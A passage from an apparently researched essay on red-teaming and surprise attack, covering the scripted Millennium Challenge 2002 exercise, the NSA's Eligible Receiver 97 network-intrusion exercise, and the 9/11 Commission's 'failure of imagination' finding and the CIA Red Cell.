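| Refused attacks on transport and tanker aircraft | Moderate to significant | Scope |
| Refused the use of chemical weapons | Significant | Scope |
| Reduced Blue's ship losses so that Blue could continue | Different conclusions, depending on whose losses the analysts used | Adjudication |
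| Replaced the Red commander's guidance from 29 July | Very significant | Adjudication |
| Scripted the surrender of two islands | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting | Adjudication |
| Scripted the Red general's location so that Blue could kill him | Very significant | Adjudication |

These ratings are the opinions of a man who distrusted the concepts before he started, but he did not rate all the problems as equally serious. He complained that the simulated news service favoured Blue and that the night rules kept changing, yet he rated the effect of both as minor or minimal.

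Red had thought of far more attacks than it could carry out. The first restriction on Red came from a 17-day gap between the last preparatory event and the start of the exercise, during which Blue's carrier and amphibious groups entered the Gulf. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire missiles at them from unidentified merchant ships, but the control group refused to allow this because nobody could revise Blue's main operational orders before play began.

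Red could not begin a significant offensive between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because the organisers lacked the staff to run the exercise around the clock. Zenko describes this as a truce that bound both sides, but the rules of 29 July, the third version within days, allowed only Blue's land forces to start combat at night.

Red also asked to shoot down an airliner carrying troops or supplies for Blue, and later a tanker aircraft. The control group refused the first request because the computer processing Blue's deployment had too little memory to change the schedule. This was a real constraint, but it meant that Blue's reinforcements would arrive on time whatever Red did.

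Organisers gave three different reasons for refusing to let Red use chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director told him this did not fit the general he was playing. Van Riper replied in his memo that the profile he had worked from included a readiness to use chemical weapons in exactly those circumstances. When Red asked again on 1 August, the control group said Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan later told reporters that a contaminated landing zone would have made Blue wait, and that he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

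The control group decided the ship losses by starting from the fleet that Blue needed and working backwards. It ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper quotes its standard, the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF, or joint task force, was Blue's force). His table lists ships that his expert considered destroyed or out of action but that the control group returned as fully operational. The Japanese admiral who restored a sunken carrier in a war game before Midway did much the same thing, although fewer troops were waiting for his game to continue.

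From 29 July the organisers took over Red's decisions. Blue had not met the conditions for its landings, so the exercise director began to send "commander's guidance" directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message contained orders for Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars, which would show Blue where they were, and to absorb the expected strikes. If that did not clear a corridor, the organisers would switch off the remaining defences. The message's writer worried that this might be "overkill". Zenko adds that Red could not fire at the transport aircraft bringing in the troops. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

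The control group also scripted parts of the ending. On 5 August Blue found that it could not gather enough force to take all four disputed islands, so the control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also wanted to capture or kill the Red general. Red had entered his position in the models on 1 August, but Blue's surveillance could not find him. The control group therefore scripted his location each day from 5 August until 9 August, when special forces killed him in a raid, as scheduled.

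Van Riper's most serious allegation concerns another planned raid, which Bell praised in a review session as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information behind the raid came directly from the control group, and somebody later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment database. If he is right, the organisers supplied a success for the concept they were supposed to be testing, and an analyst who did not know this would have counted the raid as evidence for the concept.

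### The case for carrying on

Kernan had good reasons to restart the exercise after the fleet sank. Real paratroopers, marines and aircrews were waiting to practise a landing, and because of operations in Afghanistan, he could borrow their aircraft and ships only for short periods. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation. If he had ended the exercise there, he would have lost most of the training and any chance to learn about the later stages of the campaign.

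Exercises also ordinarily continue after one side has lost, just as a football team keeps playing a training match after conceding an early goal. Early defeats can be instructive because the players get another try, and Bell said everybody had learned "a great lesson" from the loss of his ships.

Kernan also argued that Van Riper had misunderstood the event, thinking of it as an exercise when the command was running an experiment. The distinction is sound. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, by two members of another red team that supported Millennium Challenge, gives the Naval War College's definitions. In an exercise, real forces or staffs practise particular procedures. An experiment uses a repeatable method to test a hypothesis.

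But calling the event an experiment, as Kernan did, made the loss of free play more serious, because training can work well with a scripted enemy. Cash, who had once run the Army's National Training Center in California, explained that the commander of the opposing force there creates set conditions for the visiting unit and is not free to do as he likes. If the aim is to practise crossing a minefield, the trainer must make sure there is one. A test of whether a concept defeats a determined enemy, however, needs an enemy whose decisions can change the outcome.

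Cash made a different distinction, between an opposing force that fights Blue and a red team that attacks an idea from the day someone writes it down. He thought Van Riper had confused the two. As a concept developer, Cash said, he wanted a concept to fail so that he could record why and try to repair it. This is a good principle, and the opening strike had given him such a failure, but the scripting that followed is hard to reconcile with it.

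Van Riper used the same distinction as Kernan but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures. He seems to have been right about the later part of Millennium Challenge. The command was running a war game, an experiment and a live exercise at once, and whenever they conflicted, it kept to the live exercise's timetable.

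### The claims of validation

The dispute became public in August, when the *Army Times* published Van Riper's complaints from a leaked email. According to Zenko, officials replied that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he absolutely believed that nobody had rigged it. *Signal*, a trade magazine, reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" the concepts. GAO criticised the lack of performance measures but wrote in the same report that Millennium Challenge had validated the results of earlier experiments. GAO published the report two weeks after the exercise, when, by Kernan's account, a team of 200 was still struggling with the data.

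The final report contradicts these claims, but not consistently. Its opening summary, which the Hoover Institution has published, calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". In a later passage that Zenko quotes, the command admits that it eventually restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". This admission is stronger evidence than anything in Van Riper's memo, because it went against the command's own interest.

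The public did not learn of the admission for years. Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to senior officers at the command and never received a response, though Kernan told reporters he had read it.

The command's formal recommendations were more cautious than its publicity. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready. He held back operational net assessment because the tools for it did not exist, and effects-based operations because "it ain't ready yet", though he still expected effects-based operations to become the way the country fought. Myers concluded that the joint force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale the command wanted, but could within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the recommendations.

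The two concepts that went forward were the standing headquarters and a group that linked commanders with civilian departments. The concepts held back were the ones Red had challenged most directly. Red's challenges therefore had more influence than the usual story of a suppressed red team suggests. Bell also set up at least 20 red teams in later commands, by his own estimate.

*Six Rules for Wargaming* traces the validation problem to the people in charge. The staff who had developed the concepts oversaw the red, blue and control teams and ran the analysis. Independent analysts had studied the concepts in smaller events and recommended scrapping them, and the command replaced those analysts with its own. One of the two writers had researched the exercise for his university course, but both had been on a red team, so their account is hardly neutral. Still, their point about incentives does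 not depend on anyone's bad faith. An officer who has worked on a concept for two years will easily believe that a software fault caused an embarrassing result, particularly when software faults did cause some of the results.

### Which claims the exercise could support

Until the fleet sank, the exercise could have produced evidence for or against the main hypothesis, though only from a single trial. Its clearest finding was that operational net assessment had not warned the staff of a large attack, even though a rehearsal and a written assessment had pointed to one. Faults in the ship models do not affect this finding, because the staff missed these signs before any missile was fired. The strike was much weaker evidence of how many ships a real fleet would lose.

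The strike is weaker evidence of a flaw in the concept because faults in the exercise helped Red. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer gives the whole concept a 30% chance of having a serious flaw, and Red's attack would succeed 80% of the time if the flaw is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. A successful attack then raises the chance of a flaw to 77%. If misplaced ships and disabled defences raise the attack's success rate against a sound concept to 40%, the same result raises the chance of a flaw to only 46%. The command would have been right to discount the strike for this reason, but not to ignore it.

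Restrictions imposed at the start required Red to let Blue enter the Gulf unopposed and to take nights off. These rules made Red's task harder, so they cannot explain its success, but they would have made a Blue victory less impressive.

After 29 July the exercise could no longer show that the concepts would defeat a determined enemy. If the organisers ensure that Blue wins, it wins whether the concepts are sound or flawed. The chance of catching a fault in the formula for a clean test given earlier is then zero, so an observer who thought on 29 July that there was a 30% chance of a serious flaw should still have thought so on 15 August.

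Claims about the defeat of particular Red forces have the same weakness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports an Air Force commander's statement that stealth aircraft had "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences. If they did this after the organisers had told Red to reveal those defences and let them be hit, the success is weak evidence of what stealth can do. Blue's record against ballistic missiles is also weak evidence. Van Riper calculated that Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 of a planned type had arrived a year early.

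The later stages could still support claims that did not depend on the enemy's actions. Bell kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from a transport aircraft, with a break of only about 15 minutes, using equipment that cost around $500,000. This showed that the equipment worked, but not whether it would work under attack. The standing headquarters had an even better test before play began. The corps that was supposed to lead Blue had left for Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said that the specialists helped the replacement corps do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. He had no second headquarters for comparison, but this work was not scripted.

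The command could have restarted the exercise without claiming to have validated its concepts. It could have reported the first run as a loss, along with the modelling faults, and treated the later runs as training. According to War on the Rocks, the organisers restored Blue's forces several times and took capabilities away from Red each time, until Blue could compete. A record of what Red lost at each step would have roughly measured how much help the concepts needed. The control group promised Red that the analysis would include the earlier runs, but the analysis left them out.

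## Eligible Receiver 1997, an exercise that changed official belief

Five years before Millennium Challenge, a red team from the NSA broke into American military computers during an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, and senior officials believed the result. Writers on computer security often treat the exercise as the moment when the Pentagon began to take network attacks seriously. The released papers support much of that story, but repairing the networks took much longer than convincing officials.

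### The simulated attack and the real one

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, directed a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver to test how the Pentagon handled crises. The main official source for the 1997 exercise is *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a Department of Defense slide set from March 1998 or later. It dates the exercise to 9–13 June and describes it as the first large test of the military's response to an attack on its information systems.

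Martelle (2018) writes in *Eligible Receiver 97*, an essay that accompanied newly released files, that the red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba. In the scenario, the three states wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards them.

In the first phase, the organisers simulated an attack on power and telephone systems in eight American cities and on the island of Oahu, based on known weaknesses. Ellie Padgett, whose NSA office supplied the red team, later explained the plan for the 911 emergency number to an audience in Congress. According to *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998), a scripted Internet message would announce a fault on the line, and people would overload it by calling to check. This is plausible, but the exercise did not test whether enough people would read the message and call.

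The second phase took place on live military networks. The red team entered computers, changed and removed data, interrupted e-mail and cut off telephones. Its priority targets were the National Military Command Center (which would transmit the president's orders in a war), four military commands and the Defense Logistics Agency. The Department of Defense's after-action slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, list technical visits to all six organisations in the following weeks, which suggests that the team got into each of them.

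Martelle also describes a third, physical part. In the scenario, North Korean special forces hijacked a ship, and attackers struck satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii and took hostages. He thinks role-players carried out the hijacking at sea, but it is unclear how much of the rest they acted out.

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, called the exercise "no-notice", but the officers on the Joint Staff's crisis team plainly knew about it, even if the people running the networks did not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for Exercise Eligible Receiver 97-1* (1997) set up the team at ten on the first morning to inform an "exercise" Chairman and Secretary of Defense.

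The defenders noticed very little, and the official slides record "little capability" to detect or assess attacks and great difficulty in identifying who was behind them. In *Observation Report*, Marine Major General Michael Byron found it hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, a distinction that would decide whether the police or the military took charge. He also complained that the scripted list of events gave his policy planners no role. When they tried to explain what a strategic attack would mean for policy, someone dismissed this as "irrelevant to the exercise". The red team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, recalled that the team used only about 30% of what it could have used.

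### What the public record leaves out

The Pentagon has withheld 13 of the 26 pages of the after-action slides, including all four between the heading "What happened?" and the first observations. Martelle traced one large release of files to a request by Captain Michael Sare, who had led the red team. Sare and Abernethy have campaigned for years to make the exercise public, which has helped historians, but both men have an interest in how people remember it.

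Most of the vivid details come from Kaplan's (2016) *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, an excerpt from his book *Dark Territory*. In his account, some computers had no password and others used "12345". NSA staff searched Pentagon rubbish for passwords, and a caller who claimed to be from the IT department got one from the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate by asking for it. The official slides blame poor security practices in general terms, which is consistent with Kaplan's account, but they include none of these stories. Some later accounts also claim more than the official papers do.

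| Subject | Official papers | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on power grids | Simulation based on assessed weaknesses | Real break-ins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* |
| Military systems entered | "Many computer systems" | The entire defence network in four days, according to Kaplan |
| Effective response | None in the released pages | One Marine officer who took a server offline, according to Kaplan |

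The error about power grids matters most because it presents an assumption of the scenario as a finding. The four-day figure is also misleading, since Kaplan himself writes that the team spent three and a half months studying the networks and choosing its targets before the exercise began.

### From the first briefings to Cyber Command

Briefings began within two weeks. The after-action slides record one on 26 June for the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, which was already studying threats to power, telephones, banking and other essential services. A briefing for the Secretary of Defense was due on 3 July. The commission reported that autumn, and President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure in May 1998.

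The exercise was one of several influences on that directive. At a June 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998), Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet called Eligible Receiver a "wake-up call of the highest order". But he also said that the commission's report and an intelligence estimate on foreign threats had prompted significant activity in government and industry.

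By then the Pentagon had suffered a real attack. From 1 to 26 February 1998, intruders entered unclassified military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and the intruders had hidden their location by connecting through computers in the United Arab Emirates, so officials had to consider whether a hostile state was responsible. The FBI eventually traced the attacks to two 16-year-old boys in California, and Israeli police arrested a hacker who may have tutored them.

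The Department of Defense slides present Solar Sunrise as confirmation of the exercise. Solar Sunrise did confirm the exercise's findings about the defenders, who again lacked good detection, clear legal powers and an organisation that could respond quickly, but it was poor evidence that an enemy could cripple American forces, because the boys did not damage the systems or data they reached.

A second case, Moonlight Maze, was more serious. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1999 that hackers apparently based in Russia had spent more than a year copying technical research, including missile guidance programs, from unclassified government computers. According to the newspaper, this had "proved the case". The intrusions showed that foreign hackers could keep getting in for a long time, but copying files is easier than disrupting a war. In the same article, John Gilligan, who ran information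 systems at the Energy Department, said an attacker would have to work hard to shut down even part of the electricity grid, and that a digital Pearl Harbor would require a lot of inside information.

In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks. Its first commander, Air Force general John Campbell, had briefed senior officials on the exercise. The task force moved to US Space Command in October 1999 and later, after changes of name and mission, became part of US Cyber Command. On 4 May 2018, as Slayton recounts in *Making Cyber Warriors Emerge*, Cyber Command became a full combatant command, equal in rank to the commands for the Pacific or the Middle East. Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver "led directly" to all this. That seems fair for the task force, but the 2018 command came after twenty years of real attacks and reorganisations.

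### Why officials believed it

Evidence of the same weakness had been available for years, but neither tests on live systems nor real attacks had persuaded the leadership. Tenet told the Senate that a Defense Department organisation had launched 38,000 test attacks on the department's own systems in 1995. They succeeded 65% of the time, and 63% of the attacks went undetected. An Air Force centre that Minihan had commanded was also detecting frequent break-ins by real hackers, but according to Kaplan few senior officers cared. The National Security Archive files a Navy incident report from October 1996 under Moonlight Maze, so that campaign may have begun before the exercise.

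A senior sponsor was not enough to change official belief either. Minihan had the idea for the exercise and spent a year getting permission, which required the Secretary of Defense's written consent. Without him it would probably not have happened. But when he briefed John Hamre, the incoming deputy secretary of defense, on information warfare and the larger budget it needed a few weeks before the exercise, Hamre replied, "Ken, you're giving me a headache." Hamre distrusted the NSA and had been trying to cut its funds. After hearing the results that summer, he asked the assembled officers who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew.

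This is the best evidence that the exercise changed an official's mind, since the sponsor and his message were the same both times. But it is a single anecdote from Kaplan, and Hamre had also changed jobs in between. As the Pentagon's comptroller he had good reason to doubt a request for money, but as deputy secretary he would have to answer for a failure.

At that second meeting, Sare brought photographs of password lists found in the rubbish and recordings of officers reading out their passwords over the telephone. This evidence would have been hard to dispute. Nobody needed an umpire to decide whether the team had got in, whereas the sinking of a simulated fleet depends on a model that critics can challenge.

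The military consequences of a break-in are less certain. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (1998), summarising Minihan's testimony, concluded that the team had "proved that they could deny our military the ability to deploy forces". Whether the team could have done so depends on how commanders would cope with dead telephones and false e-mails, which an umpire has to judge. The recordings could not show this, but they may have made listeners readier to accept the claim about deployment.

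The weak tools made the team's success harder to explain away. To use invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the networks are badly defended. A team with the NSA's secret tools might break into a badly defended network 95% of the time and a well-defended one 60% of the time, so its success would raise his estimate only to 40%. If a team with public tools would succeed 80% of the time against bad defences and 5% of the time against good ones, its success would raise his estimate to 87%.

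The official slides confirm that the team used only commonly available tools. According to Kaplan, NSA lawyers imposed this restriction, so it may not have been meant to make the result more convincing. Minihan told the Senate in a written statement, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, that a "moderately sophisticated adversary" could cause considerable damage with fewer than thirty people. But his own team consisted of professionals who had months to prepare and colleagues who could walk around the Pentagon.

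The lack of warning also made the results harder to dismiss. If the defenders had known about the test, they could have changed their passwords for the week, and officials would have learned little about an ordinary day. Minihan's statement and the after-action slides both support this explanation of the exercise's influence, but the 1995 attacks had also gone mostly unnoticed, and they affected senior officials much less.

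Hamre's reaction came in 1997, so the Solar Sunrise attacks of 1998 cannot explain it. The task force came ten months after Solar Sunrise and eighteen months after the exercise, and either or both could have prompted it.

The organisers also had little reason to overrule this red team. In *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015), Stanford researcher Herb Lin said that when network attackers succeed too quickly in a large military exercise, organisers often restart it with limits on the red team so that other training can continue. The network attack was the main part of Eligible Receiver, so the red team's success did not spoil the exercise. In the scripted exercise of 2002, by contrast, thousands of troops were waiting to practise a landing.

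One case cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed, because they were all present by the end of 1998. The comparison with 1995 helps only a little, since Tenet's summary omits who sponsored those attacks, what tools the testers used and how they presented the results. A second exercise with the same sponsor and kind of briefing, but with the NSA's secret tools, would have helped isolate the effect of using weak tools, but the released papers contain no record of one.

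### Belief without repair

In early July 1997, technicians were still restoring the systems the red team had attacked. The NSA had sent about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the Pentagon's networks, and expected to send the rest by 1 August. The Joint Staff also planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises.

Less than eight months after the exercise, the boys in California got in through an already well-known flaw. It is not public whether that flaw was on the NSA's list. Minihan told the Senate that the weaknesses they used were "relatively easily fixed", yet nobody had fixed them on those machines.

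One obstacle was that the Pentagon did not know its own networks well enough. Padgett said the exercise had taught officials to keep a map of their equipment, its operating systems and its connections. Staffing was another problem. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) describes how the technical staff was shrinking while the set of systems an enemy could attack was growing.

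The military may also have favoured a new command over routine maintenance because a command carried more status. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (Slayton, 2021), a history of the US military's network specialists, finds that work against adversaries was more readily recognised as warfighting than work on vulnerabilities. An officer could advance his career by commanding a task force, whereas nobody would see the attack a technician had prevented by patching a server.

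Lin described a "flurry of activity" after the exercise, followed by years in which attention to network security rose and fell with the news. Later audits of military networks kept finding known faults that nobody had repaired.

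## The 9/11 Commission and the failure of imagination

Eligible Receiver took place because a senior officer thought of the attack and spent a year getting permission to try it. Nobody with comparable influence did the same for an attack with hijacked airliners. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men seized four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, made up of five Republicans and five Democrats, investigated the attacks and issued a unanimous report in July 2004. The commission wrote in its executive summary that "the most important failure was one of imagination".

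### The four steps in chapter 11

The Commission used the word "imagination" in two senses. In the summary it mostly meant a sense of scale, because the Commission did not believe leaders had understood how grave the threat was. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism, issued in 1997, included three sentences on Osama bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, sent the national security adviser an angry note a week before the attacks, but even he asked her to imagine hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

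The second sense is narrower and closer to red-teaming. In chapter 11 of the report, *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the Commission took aircraft used as weapons as its test case and called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The routine it had in mind was an old one. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for avoiding surprise attack, mainly by the Soviet Union, and the Commission reduced them to four steps:

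1. Work out how an enemy could mount a surprise attack.
2. For the most dangerous methods, list the signs that preparations would leave.
3. Look for those signs where this is feasible.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous methods, or at least arrange to get earlier warning of them.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do a red-team analysis of how terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The Commission believed that one would soon have identified the plotters' main difficulty, which was recruiting someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. An obvious warning sign would therefore be suspected extremists taking lessons on large jets. Nobody had listed this sign, so nobody was looking for it when an FBI agent in Phoenix reported his suspicions about flight students in July 2001. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved oddly at a flight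 school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warnings of an attack.

The agencies applied the old methods to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the Commission judged that otherwise the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, who spent most of their time on questions about intelligence collection. It set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

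It is reasonable to think a red team would have noticed the shortage of pilots, since anyone planning the attack on paper would soon have to ask who would fly the planes. But the commissioners were judging in hindsight, already knowing that the hijackers had gone to flight school.

### Scenarios that officials had considered

In April 2004 President Bush said that nobody in his government could "envision flying airplanes into buildings on such a massive scale". He was probably right about the scale, but several people had envisioned the method. The Commission's chapter records most of the cases below.

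| Date | Scenario | Who considered it | Whether it reached anyone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A plane flown into CIA headquarters | Two men plotting to bomb airliners from Manila | One of them told the Philippine authorities. A presidential commission on aviation security later left suicide hijackings out of its report |
| 1996 | An air attack on the Atlanta Olympics | Clarke | Yes. The Pentagon declined to contribute, so he tried to build an air-defence plan with Treasury resources |
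| August and September 1998 | Libyans crashing a plane into the World Trade Center; a plane full of explosives flown into an American city | Intelligence informants | Yes. The aviation authority received such reports, but nobody could corroborate these two |
| 1998 | A stolen Learjet full of explosives flown at Washington | Clarke, in a paper exercise | Yes. Officials from three agencies took part but did not resolve the problem |
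| 1998 to 2001 | Suicide hijacking | The aviation authority's security office | Yes. The authority could change the defences itself |
| 1999 to 2001 | Hijacked airliners flown at targets that included the World Trade Center | Air-defence exercise planners | Yes, but only for air defence |
| April 2001 | A hijacked airliner flown into the Pentagon | Air-defence exercise planners | Yes. The Pentagon rejected the scenario |
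| Before the attacks | The legal problems of shooting down a hijacked American plane | A Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative | The Commission names nobody who acted on it |
| July 2001 | Extremists training at American flight schools | The FBI agent in Phoenix | Not the aviation authority, which learned of his memo well after the attacks |

Most of these scenarios therefore reached someone who could have changed the defences. They had much less influence on what intelligence the agencies collected, and the CIA wrote no analysis of possible hijackings.

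Clarke's Learjet exercise was probably the most useful of them, because it exposed a specific fault. Pentagon officials told him they could launch fighters, but would need the president's permission to shoot and had no mechanism for requesting it. Nobody had fixed this fault by 11 September, three years after the paper exercise found it. That day, permission reached the air-defence sector 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed, and it never reached the pilots. A working procedure might not have saved anyone, since the fighters also did not know where to go.

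NORAD, the air-defence command, confirmed to *USA Today* that it had held hijacking drills, in an article reprinted in *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day* (Schakowsky, 2004). In them, it practised tracking and intercepting planes and coordinating with other agencies. In nearly all the drills, the hijacked plane came from abroad, which gave the defenders time to identify it. NORAD said real aircraft had stood in for the hijacked planes, but the blogger oredigger61, a former member of the Commission's staff, writes in *9-11* that the hijackings in the exercises existed only on paper. Both accounts may be right, if they describe different drills. The blogger says the exercise hijackings prepared nobody for the attacks, though he thinks NORAD's general training helped its response on the day.

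The Commission found that planners rejected the Pentagon scenario because they thought it unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in the press report *Pentagon crash ‘too unrealistic’*, said that it "would have become a whole exercise in and of itself". The concern about distraction had nothing to do with how likely such an attack was. The organisers of Millennium Challenge faced a similar conflict a year later, between what the red team wanted to do and what the schedule allowed.

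### How the aviation authority ranked the threat

In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set security rules for American airlines, wrote a paper on the hijacking threat from bin Laden that listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among a few main possibilities. The analysts judged it unlikely, an option of last resort, because the hijackers would have no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. They tried to reason from the enemy's side, but they assumed that al-Qaeda wanted prisoners released, as earlier hijackers had. The Commission thought the CIA's analysts could have helped them understand al-Qaeda's aims.

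The same judgment shaped what the FAA told airlines. According to UPI's *New Sept. 11 report shows U.S. blunders* (2005), the FAA warned airports in spring 2001 that a hijacker who intended to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. But the 9/11 Commission staff statement *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* quotes a presentation from 2000 and early 2001 in which the FAA added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

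The ranking also affected the defences. A computer programme selected passengers for extra scrutiny, and on 11 September the selection procedures picked out at least nine of the nineteen hijackers. Selection affected only checked luggage, because the FAA was mainly worried about a bomber who would check a bag and not board the flight. Staff scanned some of the hijackers' bags for explosives and held others until the owners had boarded. Four of the nine had no checked bags, so selection had no effect on them.

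Jane Garvey, then head of the FAA, told the Commission that everyone in aviation security had to spend limited resources on the threats that history and current intelligence made a priority. Past attacks did give them reason to focus on bombs, since the last major terrorist attack on an American airliner was the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, and hijackings had killed far fewer people. It was less sensible for some officials to treat a decade without a domestic hijacking as proof that checkpoints worked, because outside auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses for twenty years and the FAA had its own red team testing the checkpoints.

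### Was it a failure of imagination?

The FAA's 1999 paper is hard to reconcile with the Commission's phrase "failure of imagination" if the phrase refers to the method of attack, because the agency imagined a suicide hijacking and then gave it too low a priority. The phrase fits the scale of the attack better, since hardly anybody in government expected thousands of deaths in one morning.

Other critics blame the way the agencies were organised. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and the FBI had not adapted to the end of the Cold War. The Commission's own evidence supports her. Its report lists ten missed opportunities, eight of which concern two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, or the meeting in Kuala Lumpur where the CIA first noticed them. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not put him on a watchlist,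 which it could have done without anticipating an attack with airliners. The Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. But its main recommendations were mostly to unify the agencies and share information better, which would address a failure of organisation more than one of imagination.

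Hindsight makes the airliner scenario look more prominent than it was. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, because there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats. A later staff report, summarised in JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005), counted at least 52 warnings about al-Qaeda that reached the FAA between April and 11 September 2001, none of them specific enough to trigger particular precautions.

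Paul Pillar, who had led analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999, wrote a few months before the attacks that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because most terrorism was not catastrophic. He was right about that, and planning around typical attacks is a good way to allocate an ordinary year's budget, but it works badly for an event that kills more people than all the others together.

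The judge Richard Posner was more pessimistic about reform. According to Anderson's *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he believed that there are strong limits on preventing surprise attacks, that the United States had probably already reached them, and that reform might solve some problems while making others worse. A witness testifying to Congress agreed that intelligence work needed more imagination, but said it also depended on judgment, common sense and a proper allocation of resources (Brookings Institution, *The 9/11 Commission Report*).

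### From a list of scenarios to a ranking

The Commission's four steps partly answer these objections. The Commission wrote that the challenge was to test the scenarios and turn them into action, so it did not treat imagining an attack as enough. Steps two and three also provide a way to rank the scenarios.

As an invented example, suppose an agency has a list of 200 attack scenarios that it considers equally likely, and an enemy is preparing one of them. If the agency picks eleven at random to study closely, it has a 5.5% chance of including the real one. Now suppose each scenario has a sign that appears 90% of the time if the enemy is preparing that attack and 5% of the time if not. On average, about eleven scenarios will show their sign, and the real one will be among them 90% of the time. The agency now knows which eleven to study, although any one of them is still probably a false alarm.

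The method depends on signs that rarely have an innocent explanation. If half of the harmless scenarios also showed their signs, about 100 would need attention. Flight training alone would have been a poor sign, because many foreigners learn to fly in the United States. Moussaoui stood out more at a school where students were usually airline pilots with several thousand hours of experience. He had paid nearly $9,000 in cash that he could not explain, and he was particularly interested in how the aircraft's doors worked.

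Step two also has a gap. It starts from the most dangerous possibilities, which somebody has to choose before collecting any evidence, and the FAA would probably have left out suicide hijacking. Schelling's planners, who confused the unfamiliar with the improbable, would have done the same. But listing signs costs much less than strengthening cockpit doors, so an agency can do it even for scenarios it thinks unlikely.

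### The CIA Red Cell

Just after the attacks, before the Commission began its work, CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell, a small group of analysts, and told them to think unconventionally and challenge the agency's usual views. Its early papers included some on how al-Qaeda might strike next. The Red Cell practises alternative analysis and produces short speculative papers for senior officials. Unlike a red team in an exercise, it has no blue side to play against.

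In 2010 WikiLeaks published two of these papers. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other was about how to keep the French and German publics from turning against the war in Afghanistan. Neither was about how an enemy might attack the United States, so by then the Cell's work covered much more than the problem that prompted its creation.

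The Red Cell's effect is largely unknown. Its survival suggests that senior officials found it worth keeping, but they might keep it because its papers are interesting to read. The CIA has not published a list of the Cell's scenarios to compare with later events, or an account of decisions that changed because of them. The Cell also covers mainly the first of the Commission's four steps, so other people have to decide what intelligence to collect and which defences to pay for.

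### What the inquiry could and could not settle

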